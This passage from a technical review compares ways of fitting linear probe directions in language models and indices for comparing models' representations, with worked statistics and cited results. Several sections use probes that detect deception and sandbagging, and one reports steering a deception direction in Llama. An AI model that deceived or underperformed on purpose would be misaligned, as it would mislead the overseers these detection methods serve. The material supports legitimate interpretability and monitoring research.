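The Fisher discriminant also needs a setting, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than coordinates has no inverse. Researchers therefore add a constant λ to its diagonal, and a large λ moves the result towards the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the best direction for detection differs from the best one for steering. It also reports the average within-class variance per coordinate, which was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A λ of 1 would outweigh the covariance in Llama but have little effect on typical directions in Gemma, so the same code could return nearly the mean difference for Llama and nearly the Fisher discriminant for Gemma.

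Many researchers avoid this problem by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting the probe. The fitted weights then apply to the rescaled activations, so *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that researchers have to divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before comparing probes. The converted probe gives the same scores on the raw activations as the original probe gives on the rescaled ones.

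### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues (2014) distinguished between a classifier's weights, which are used to extract a property from the data, and the pattern it detects, which describes how the data change when the property changes.

For example, let s be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let t depend only on the topic. Suppose a model stores s + t in coordinate 1 and t in coordinate 2. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting coordinate 2 removes the topic and leaves s. The mean difference between true and false statements is (2, 0), since coordinate 2 has the same average for both. Anyone who read the probe's weights as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that coordinate 2 responds to truth.

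The pattern for a probe w is Σ_h·w, where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of all activations regardless of label. Each entry is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. If a fraction π of the examples are positive, then Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, and for the Fisher discriminant

Σ_h·Σ⁻¹δ = δ + π(1 − π)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)δ.

The right-hand side is a multiple of δ, so the Fisher discriminant's pattern is the mean difference, up to scale. A low cosine between the discriminant's weights and the mean difference is therefore no evidence that the model has two representations of the property. Researchers should compare weights with weights and patterns with patterns. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues that, in neural networks generally, classifier weights can predict a concept accurately while poorly estimating the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

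When an invertible linear map A takes one model's activations to another's, the Fisher discriminant gives each input the same score in both models, but the mean difference generally doesn't. If δ is the first model's mean difference and Σ is its within-class covariance, the discriminant is Σ⁻¹δ in the first model and (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹δ in the second. Its dot product with Ax therefore equals the first discriminant's dot product with x.

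Probe directions that detect a behaviour equally well can differ greatly in how well they steer it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) fitted deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B. With scores averaged over tokens, the mean-difference and logistic probes both reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out texts of the same kind as the training texts. They then added each direction to the activations for honest dialogues and asked the model whether the assistant had been deceptive. At the highest steering strength, the mean difference shifted the answer by 1.53 times the usual gap between the model's answers for honest and deceptive dialogues, while the logistic direction shifted it by 0.13 times that gap. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers where it steered best. For sycophancy,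 the direction from an attention probe steered better than the mean difference.

### Measured cosines between fitting methods

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the methods diverge on the same activations. They gave models conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for JSON and a user message that asks for plain English, and used probes to predict which instruction the response would follow. They fitted the mean difference, the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, then repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

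The cosines in the table are absolute values averaged over layers. The accuracies are balanced (averaged over the two classes) and come from each method's best layer. The last row is for a classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording style of the two instructions, and which instruction came from the system.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, mean difference and Fisher | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
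| Cosine, mean difference and logistic | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Cosine, Fisher and logistic | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |
| Accuracy, mean difference | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, logistic | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, Fisher | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy, prompt details only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The three probes differ too much in accuracy to be equivalent classifiers, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe them that way. In all three models, the mean difference does about as well as the classifier that does not use the activations. Its near-zero cosine with the Fisher discriminant is therefore a comparison between a good probe and one that may detect little beyond the type of conflict. The Fisher and logistic probes make the fairest comparison because both clearly beat that baseline. Their cosines of about 0.3 are well above zero but still correspond to angles of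 around 70 degrees.

The dataset probably contributes to the divergence. It pools 41 kinds of conflict, from output format to tone, and some are much more likely than others to end in the system's favour. The mean difference therefore reflects both the outcome and the kind of conflict. Even the Fisher discriminant doesn't seem to detect one general property. When the researchers trained it on one category of conflict and tested it on another, its mean accuracy was 0.50 on Qwen and 0.56 on gpt-oss, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category.

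Other datasets give much closer agreement. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, fitted probes on Qwen3-0.6B to distinguish 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length. The mean difference and the logistic probe both reached an AUROC of 1.00 at their best layers. The cosine similarity between their directions averaged 0.85 across the 28 layers, with a high of up to 0.99 in the first layers and a low of about 0.75 around layer 15. The task was easy, since a classifier based only on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.991.

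Nabi also argues that the distinction lies along a single direction, because one direction does as well as the full probe with 1,024 weights. This comparison can't rule out several useful directions, because a linear probe always scores activations along a single direction. Nabi's other observation, that different directions can all reach the maximum AUROC, describes the middle layers better.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports mean cosines of 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model between logistic and mean-difference directions for compassion. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 on Llama but 0.80 on Qwen. The paper attributes the lower figure to the greater overlap between the two classes on Qwen, because the logistic direction turns away from the mean difference when that improves accuracy. A strong regularization penalty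 could also explain the high cosines, since it pulls the logistic direction towards the mean difference.

Changing the fitting method can therefore leave a direction almost unchanged or make it nearly perpendicular to the original, depending on the dataset and settings. Researchers who use different methods on different models can't attribute a low cosine to the models unless they also measure the cosine between the directions those methods produce within each model.

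### Sample size

A probe can become accurate long before its direction settles. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Stories to Features* with Feature Stories, a dataset of about two million short stories written by two language models. The dataset covers 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as pursuing a goal honestly versus exploiting the reward system. Each side of a pair has 1,000 stories, spread across five languages and ten genres.

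They computed mean-difference directions from independent samples of stories on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The ranges below are the medians for the three models.

| Stories per pole | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

A short calculation explains the cosines. Suppose a researcher estimates the true mean difference δ from n texts per class. The estimate is δ + e, where e is a random error with an average squared length of v/n, and v is the variance within each class, summed over all coordinates and both classes. If this variance is spread over many dimensions, the errors from two independent samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to δ. The dot product of the two estimates is then about |δ|², and each has a squared length of about |δ|² + v/n. Their cosine is therefore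 about

|δ|² / (|δ|² + v/n) = n / (n + k), where k = v/|δ|².

The constant k is the number of texts per class at which the error is as long as the true difference. An agreement of 0.43 with 8 stories implies a k of about 10.6. The formula then predicts 0.92 with 128 stories, which matches the measured range. With 32 examples per class, the size of Mitra's sandbagging dataset, a typical Feature Stories concept would reach an agreement of only about 0.75.

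Matched texts reduce the noise. The two stories in each matched pair share a setting and characters, but the samples in the table were drawn without keeping pairs together. When Scherbakov and colleagues kept the pairs together, the cosine was 0.988 to 0.990 between samples of 250 stories per pole and 0.994 to 0.995 between samples of 500. These figures imply a k of about 2.8, so a matched sample is about as precise as an unmatched sample roughly four times its size.

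Accuracy falls less than agreement because most of the error lies in directions that barely affect the ranking of texts. Each estimate has a cosine of √(n/(n + k)) with the true direction, which is 0.66 for 8 stories. If activations varied equally in all directions, the separation D would shrink by the same factor. A separation of 4 standard deviations would fall to 2.6, which would lower the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.968. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which may explain why the measured AUROCs were lower than this calculation predicts.

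Some properties need far more examples than others before their directions settle. In all three models, the directions for truthfulness versus lying and for goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization were among the slowest 5% to settle. The main predictor was vocabulary, with directions settling more slowly when the stories for the two poles used similar words. Directions may therefore be noisiest for some of the properties safety researchers care about most.

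More data from the same source doesn't remove differences between sources. Scherbakov and colleagues also computed a direction from each of the two writing models' stories and compared them. The median AUROC on the other writer's stories was 0.993 to 0.998, but the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees. With 500 stories per pole from each writer, sampling noise alone would have left the cosine above 0.99, so the difference came mostly from switching writers.

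### The noise ceiling

Sampling noise limits the cosine between two models even if their true directions are identical. Suppose a researcher has aligned the models' coordinates perfectly. Let r_A be the cosine between two independent estimates within model A, and r_B the same for model B. An estimate in A then has a cosine of about √r_A with the true direction, and an estimate in B has a cosine of about √r_B. Because the errors are independent, the cosine between the two estimates is about

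√(r_A·r_B).

If both models have a within-model agreement of 0.43, as with 8 stories per pole, the measured cosine between them would be only about 0.43 even if their true directions were identical. A measured cosine of 0.30 would then be evidence of fairly close agreement, since dividing it by this ceiling of 0.43 gives an estimated true cosine of 0.70. Without the within-model figures, a reader might take 0.30 as evidence that the models differ substantially.

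Most researchers have only one full dataset, but they can split it in half and compare the directions from the two halves. Each half has fewer texts than the full dataset, so the agreement r between the halves is lower than it would be between two full datasets. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects r to 2r/(1 + r), which also follows from doubling n in n/(n + k). An agreement of 0.43 between halves becomes 0.60 for the full dataset.

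*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba. It tested three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama on messages from pleased and annoyed writers, with about 30 message pairs in each half. At the last token, the agreement between halves was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. The lowest value, 0.10, was for Gemma 4 E2B in Yoruba, although a logistic probe at the same layer predicted sentiment with an accuracy of 0.625. If a researcher used new texts to fit the direction in a perfectly aligned copy of this model, it would show almost no agreement with the original direction.

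The ceiling also depends on the fitting method. In all 23 cases that Said and colleagues could compare, logistic weights agreed less between halves than mean differences did. In English on Gemma 4 12B, the agreement was 0.81 for the mean difference and 0.40 for logistic weights, at a layer where a logistic probe had an accuracy of 0.99. This comparison favours the mean difference, because the researchers chose layers where it was most stable. A gap is still likely in general, because Fisher-type weights depend on thousands of variances and correlations that are hard to estimate from small samples. The ceiling should therefore be lower when comparing logistic probes between models than when comparing mean differences.

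The ceiling assumes independent errors, so it is not a strict upper bound. Said and colleagues translated native messages into English and back, then compared directions from the original and translated texts. All 15 cosines exceeded the calculated ceiling. For Hausa on Gemma 4 E2B, the cosine was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.81. The translated messages kept chance features of the original sample, such as its topics and phrasing, so the errors in the two directions were similar.

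The same problem arises when two models read the same texts. Nabi fitted probes on Qwen3-0.6B and on a version further trained by reinforcement learning, using the same 400 prompts for both. The cosine between their mean-difference directions averaged 0.45, although both probes reached an AUROC of 1.00. Nabi didn't measure agreement between halves, so it is unclear how much of the drop noise explains. The shared prompts probably made the errors similar, in which case noise would explain less of the drop. Using different texts for each model would keep the errors independent.

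High agreement between halves doesn't show that a direction represents the intended property. In one early layer of AfroLlama, sentiment directions from separate Yoruba samples had a cosine of 0.94, but the sentiment direction was almost identical to the direction for sentence length, with an absolute cosine of 0.997.

### Redundant features and score correlation

Two probes can also differ because a model stores the same property more than once. Suppose it stores a property in two perpendicular features with independent noise. On each feature, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the class means are 3 apart. If one probe reads only the first feature and the other reads only the second, both have an AUROC of Φ(3/√2), or 0.983, but the cosine between them is zero.

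Redundancy alone wouldn't make fitted probes rely on different features. In this example, the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant both weight the features equally and reach an AUROC of 0.999. Probes would diverge if something favoured one feature, such as a larger scale or a training set in which the other feature doesn't vary with the label. Two models could then contain the same two features and still have perpendicular probe directions after perfect alignment.

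Comparing scores instead of directions requires no alignment, but the result depends on which texts the researcher includes. In a set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, each single-feature score has a variance of 3.25, with 1 from noise and 2.25 from the gap between the classes. The noise is independent, so only the gap contributes to the covariance of the two scores, and their correlation is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. If only 1% of the texts are positive, the gap contributes 0.089 and the correlation falls to 0.08. If all the texts come from one class, the correlation is zero.

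The 0.69 arises only because both probes detect the label, which their AUROCs already show. The within-class correlation is more informative because it measures whether the probes also rank the positive texts similarly. Scores from Cadile's empathy probes on 12 texts had correlations of −0.06 and 0.18 between models. If those texts had been evenly split between the classes and the probes had separated them as well as they separated the earlier test set, we would expect correlations of about 0.8 even with no within-class agreement. The near-zero values therefore suggest that the texts were not evenly split or that the probes worked poorly on them.

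For two probes on the same model, accuracy limits how weak the within-class correlation can be. The correlation between the scores of a probe w and those of the Fisher discriminant is

wᵀΣΣ⁻¹δ / (√(wᵀΣw)·√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)) = D(w)/D_F,

where D_F = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) is the best possible separation. If two probes reach fractions a and b of this separation, their scores must have a within-class correlation of at least ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). Two probes that each reach 95% of the best separation must correlate at 0.80 or more. The single-feature probes reach only 71% each, which is why their correlation can be zero. AUROC can hide this shortfall, because it is 0.983 for them and 0.999 for the best probe.

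Cosine similarity can be close to zero even for two probe directions that rank texts in much the same way. In an example with two coordinates, one with 100 times the scale of the other, the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant have a cosine similarity of 0.02, but their scores have a within-class correlation of 0.71.

The accuracy limit doesn't apply across two models, because each has its own activations and its own best probe. A researcher can compare the models by scoring the same held-out texts with both probes and computing the correlation between the scores separately for positives and negatives. Noise also lowers this correlation. To correct for it, the researcher can fit two probes per model on separate training samples, measure how well their scores correlate within each class, and divide the correlation between models by the square root of the product of the two within-model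 correlations. A high corrected value would show that the models share more than the label, though this could be a surface cue such as length.

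## Similarity indices for whole representations

A similarity index compares two models' full sets of activations on the same texts and gives a single number. Unlike a correlation between probe scores, it needs no probes or labels. Most indices don't change when a model's activations are rotated, so they avoid the problem that makes a raw cosine between models uninformative. But a property such as deception may account for little of the variation in a model's activations, in which case it has little influence on the index.

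### How the indices work

Suppose a researcher runs the same n texts through models A and B and stores one activation vector per text from each model. Let X be the matrix whose rows are A's activations, with each column's average subtracted, and let Y be the same for B. Both matrices have n rows, but they can have different numbers of columns, so the models can differ in width. The formulas below use the Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F, the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. Let Q_X be a matrix whose columns are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of X.

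Linear regression predicts A's activations from B's and reports the share of variance explained, which equals ‖Q_YᵀX‖_F² / ‖X‖_F².

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one linear readout in each model such that the two readouts' scores correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. This gives p correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρ_p, where p is the smaller width. A common summary is their mean square:

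(ρ₁² + … + ρ_p²)/p = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖_F² / p.

Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of minor directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first finds each model's principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which its activations vary most. It keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99%, and applies CCA to the activations projected onto those components. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all directions but replaces the plain average of the correlations ρ_i with the weighted average Σα_iρ_i / Σα_i. The weight α_i is the sum of the absolute dot products between the i-th readout's scores and each column of X.

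Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of texts within each model and then correlates the two lists of distances. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is similar but uses dot products. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of A's activations, and YYᵀ contains the same for B. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, treated as long vectors:

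CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F).

It ranges from 0 to 1.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance scales X and Y to a Frobenius norm of 1, then finds the rotation or reflection that brings them closest together. The remaining squared distance is 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It ranges from 0, when the scaled activations match exactly after rotation or reflection, to 2.

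Mutual nearest neighbours compares only which texts are close to each other. If N_A(i) is the set of the k texts nearest to text i in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for B, the score is the average overlap:

(1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The table shows which changes to a model's activations leave each index the same.

| Index | Any invertible linear map | Rotation or reflection | Rescaling all coordinates equally |
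|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Only for the predicting model | Yes | Yes |
| CCA (mean square) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Only if it keeps the same components | Yes | Yes |
| PWCCA | No | No | Yes |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance, scaled | No | Yes | Yes |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | No | Yes | Yes |

PWCCA is the exception to rotation invariance because its weights depend on A's individual coordinates.

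### Why ignoring every linear map fails

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that an index that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations when the width is at least the number of examples. Such an index would otherwise seem ideal for comparing probes, because every linear probe has an exact counterpart after an invertible linear map.

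The proof takes two n × p matrices X and Y, where p is at least n and the n rows of each matrix are linearly independent. Adding p − n suitable rows to each gives invertible p × p matrices X′ and Y′. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is also invertible. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. An index s that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore satisfy

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

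for any third representation Z. X and Y could be any two models, so all models get the same similarity to Z.

Probe datasets often have fewer prompts than the model has dimensions. Mitra's sandbagging data consist of 64 prompts, while Gemma and Qwen have a width of 3,584. Unless some activations happened to be linearly dependent, every canonical correlation between the two models would be 1, and so would every canonical correlation between either model and a matrix of random numbers. For the same reason, a linear probe could fit any labelling of the 64 prompts perfectly.

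Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a direction is informative. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. They therefore recommend an index, such as CKA, that is unchanged by rotations and overall rescaling but not by other linear maps.

One test of the indices used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same position. Linear CKA identified this layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 11.1% for PWCCA and 10.6% for the mean square of CCA.

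CKA had no such advantage on transformers. The same test was run on ten translation encoders with 12 sublayers each, using 75,804 tokens, far more than the encoders' width. With activations taken after each sublayer's residual addition, the closest match to the residual stream, CCA picked the right sublayer 95.2% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. CCA's failure on the image classifiers is therefore not a reason to reject it for language models when tokens far outnumber coordinates.

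### Two examples where CKA misleads

CKA does not settle whether a probe for one model has a counterpart in another. The reason is clearest when CKA is written in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i·v_j)² / (√(Σ_i λ_i²) · √(Σ_j μ_j²)).

Here λ_i is the variance of A's i-th component, and u_i is the list of that component's scores on the n texts, scaled to length one. μ_j and v_j are the same quantities for B's j-th component. Each pair of components counts in proportion to the product of their variances, so the highest-variance components dominate.

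Suppose A and B share a feature with a variance of 100, and each also has a feature with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other model. Only the shared feature contributes to the numerator, which is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001, so CKA is 0.9999. If A's small feature indicates deception, a probe on A could detect deception almost perfectly. B's activations contain no information about deception, so every probe on B would have an AUROC of 0.5.

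Now suppose both models have the same two independent features. The first has variance 100 in A and 1 in B, and the second has variance 1 in A and 100 in B. The numerator of CKA is 100 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 200, so CKA is only 0.02. Yet every linear probe on A has an exact equivalent on B, because a probe with weights (a, b) on A gives each text the same score as a probe with weights (10a, b/10) on B.

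The other indices give very different answers in these two cases.

| Index | Large feature shared, small features unrelated | Same two features, scales swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.02 |
| CCA (mean square) | 0.50 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 1 |
| Linear regression | 0.99 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is identical) | 0.02 | 1.60 |

SVCCA does worst because the large feature alone explains just over 99% of the variance, so SVCCA drops the small one before the comparison. CCA, PWCCA and regression all correctly give 1 when the models differ only in scale. When the small features are unrelated, none of these three can show which property is missing, and regression still gives 0.99 because it averages over all of A's activations in proportion to variance. A more direct test would use B's activations to predict only the score of A's deception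 probe.

As in the shared-feature example, the two image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues compared component by component agreed on the largest components but not on most of the rest. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 coordinates, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes. But CKA within a single class was similar to CKA over all the images, so the agreement was not only about class labels.

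### What the indices imply about linear readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular indices, including CKA, measure how well linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over many possible targets. CKA can't settle whether a particular probe is shared. The indices differ in how strongly they penalise large readout weights.

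CKA can be derived from the scores of probes trained on random labels. Suppose each text has a random label of 1 or −1, and z is the vector of labels. The mean-difference probe for these labels on A points along Xᵀz, so its scores on the n texts are XXᵀz, up to scale. The corresponding scores on B are YYᵀz. The dot product of the two lists of scores is zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz. Because the labels are independent, its average over all labellings is the sum of the diagonal entries of XXᵀYYᵀ, which equals ‖YᵀX‖_F². Dividing this average by the root-mean-square length of each list gives CKA.

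CKA therefore measures how similarly two models' mean-difference probes score the texts, averaged over random labellings. If the researcher instead fits each probe by least squares with no penalty, the scores are Q_XQ_Xᵀz and Q_YQ_Yᵀz, and the same calculation gives the mean squared CCA correlation for models of equal width. With two classes, least squares gives the Fisher discriminant, so choosing between CKA and CCA is like choosing between the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant. In the example with swapped scales, CKA is 0.02 because the mean-difference probes rely on different features, and CCA is 1 because the Fisher discriminants agree perfectly.

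The average covers every possible labelling, and most of these are meaningless. With 1,000 texts, the labels for deception are only one of 1,000 mutually perpendicular labellings, so the index could be high even if the models' probes for deception disagreed completely. Averaging only over labellings that correspond to meaningful properties would be more relevant to probes. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* suggests changing the distribution of labellings as future work. It also leaves open how estimates of the indices behave when there are few texts.

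*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity without geometry, treating two representations as similar if neither gives any further information about the input once the other is known. This definition is too permissive for comparing linear probes. In the four-token example based on the construction by Nielsen and colleagues, each token has its own activation in both models, so either activation determines the other, and the models are perfectly similar under this definition. Yet in only one of the models can a linear probe detect whether the next token is A or B. Kornblith and colleagues had already rejected mutual information as an index, partly because it is unchanged by any invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones.

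### Tests of the indices

The indices often disagree, so researchers have looked for ways to decide which to trust. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that an index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. The paper tests PWCCA, CKA and the Procrustes distance on BERT, an early Google language model with 12 layers and a width of 768.

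One test compared copies of BERT trained from different seeds, which should count as similar. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, since it distinguished layer 7 of another copy from layers 4 and 10 of the same copy. The Procrustes distance distinguished layers only when they were four or five apart.

In the other test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and measured how much this reduced the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment. They counted a change as detected once the altered layer had a lower similarity score with the original than a layer from a different training seed did. At the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

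| Index | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore missed the loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. As in the shared-feature example, but now in a real language model, the deleted components had little variance but contained much of the information about sentiment. PWCCA rates different seeds as very dissimilar, which makes detection harder, yet it detected the loss earliest, so its result reflects real sensitivity to small components.

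Ding and colleagues then built a larger benchmark with 30,480 examples. For each index, they computed the rank correlation between the dissimilarity of two representations and the difference in the networks' performance, such as their probe accuracy. The Procrustes distance performed consistently well, while CKA and CCA each had clear weaknesses. On some tests of accuracy under unfamiliar conditions, no index did better than chance. An index scores well on this benchmark if it predicts differences in accuracy, but two models can have equally accurate probes that rely on different features, so a good score is only indirect evidence that the index can detect shared probes.

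*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 24 indices, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests check whether an index tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use models whose similarity the researchers control through training or layer position. One adds artificial cues to the training data, and these cues reveal the correct label with varying reliability. An index passes if it rates models trained with equally reliable cues as more similar than models trained with cues of different reliability. This test comes closest to addressing the possibility that two models reach similar accuracy from different information. But it concerns each model's overall reliance on a cue, so it doesn't establish whether a probe for a particular property has a counterpart in another model.

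### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. If the hypothesis is true, models from different developers should increasingly represent properties in similar ways, and weak agreement between probe directions would more likely be due to differences in coordinates or fitting methods.

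#### Chance similarity in wide and deep models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the models. One of the two biases they identify is that CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and rises as width grows relative to the number of examples. For n examples of independent random activations that vary equally in d directions, the average squared size of the cross-covariance matrix is d²/(n − 1). For the covariance matrix within one model, it is about d + d²/(n − 1), so chance-level CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 examples, this is 0.16 when d is 0.19 times n and 0.89 when d is 8 times n, the two extremes in their experiments. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so the actual bias is probably lower.

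Mutual nearest neighbours is much less affected. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

The other bias comes from searching over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of many chance values tends to exceed the highest of a few. Deeper models can therefore look more similar just because they have more pairs to compare.

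Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling. They randomly reassign one model's activations to different inputs, which destroys any real relationship, and recompute the highest similarity across layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that unrelated representations exceed only about 5% of the time. For an index with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

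or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with matching text from Wikipedia. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on distances between nearby points showed no alignment after calibration.

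The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Its proponents describe it as a weaker form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They caution that their method tests for evidence of convergence and can't prove that convergence is absent.

#### Structure or geometry

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the conclusion that only local relationships converge. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could therefore explain the contrast in their results.

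To separate the two, they needed a global index that ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n examples with the smallest total length. Their index is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. They also made stricter versions of this index and of mutual nearest neighbours, in which a shared link counts fully only if its length is the same in both models. After scaling each model's distances to a common range, they gave each shared link a weight of

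exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models. Here τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

Both indices were significantly above chance for each of the same 204 pairs and generally increased with model size. Their rank correlation across pairs was 0.968. The next table shows how much of each calibrated score remained when distances also had to agree.

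| Strictness | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter comparison inevitably lowers scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, they found that the increase in scores with model size also flattened at both scales. The scales differed much only under the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, where 89.7% of pairs were still significant for nearest neighbours and 40.2% for the spanning tree. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models. They conclude that the main divide is between which examples are related and how far apart they are, rather than between local and global structure.

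The spanning tree is less global than the argument of You and colleagues requires. They note that individual links may be short but argue that the tree as a whole has to connect every example. However, the tree always includes the link between each example and its nearest neighbour, and one link can play this role for at most two examples. At least half of the tree's links therefore connect nearest neighbours, which may explain much of the correlation of 0.968.

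Both papers find that distances converge much less than neighbour relationships, but linear probes can still carry over when distances differ. In the example with swapped scales, the two models have different distances and largely different neighbours, yet every probe in one model has an exact counterpart in the other. Agreement on neighbours doesn't guarantee a shared linear probe, since a property can be consistent among neighbours without lying along one direction. The experiments compare language models with vision or video models, and two language models trained on similar text could have much more in common.

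### Untrained models as a control

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used CKA to compare 14 instruction-tuned language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They computed it from the models' activations at the last token of each of 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They also compared untrained versions of the models with random weights.

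| Comparison | CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Questions that 0–4 models answered correctly | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Questions that 10–14 models answered correctly | 0.830 | 0.584 |

The untrained models were more similar to one another than the trained ones were. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes their representations less similar.

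Chance could account for part of the untrained models' CKA score, because the study used raw CKA with only 800 questions and most of the models have widths above 800. It can't be the whole explanation, since mutual nearest neighbours shows the same pattern and has a chance level below 0.01. The pattern probably arises because random weights roughly preserve similarities between inputs, so two untrained models both place questions close together when the questions share words or have similar lengths. A high similarity between trained models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same things unless it exceeds the similarity between untrained models.

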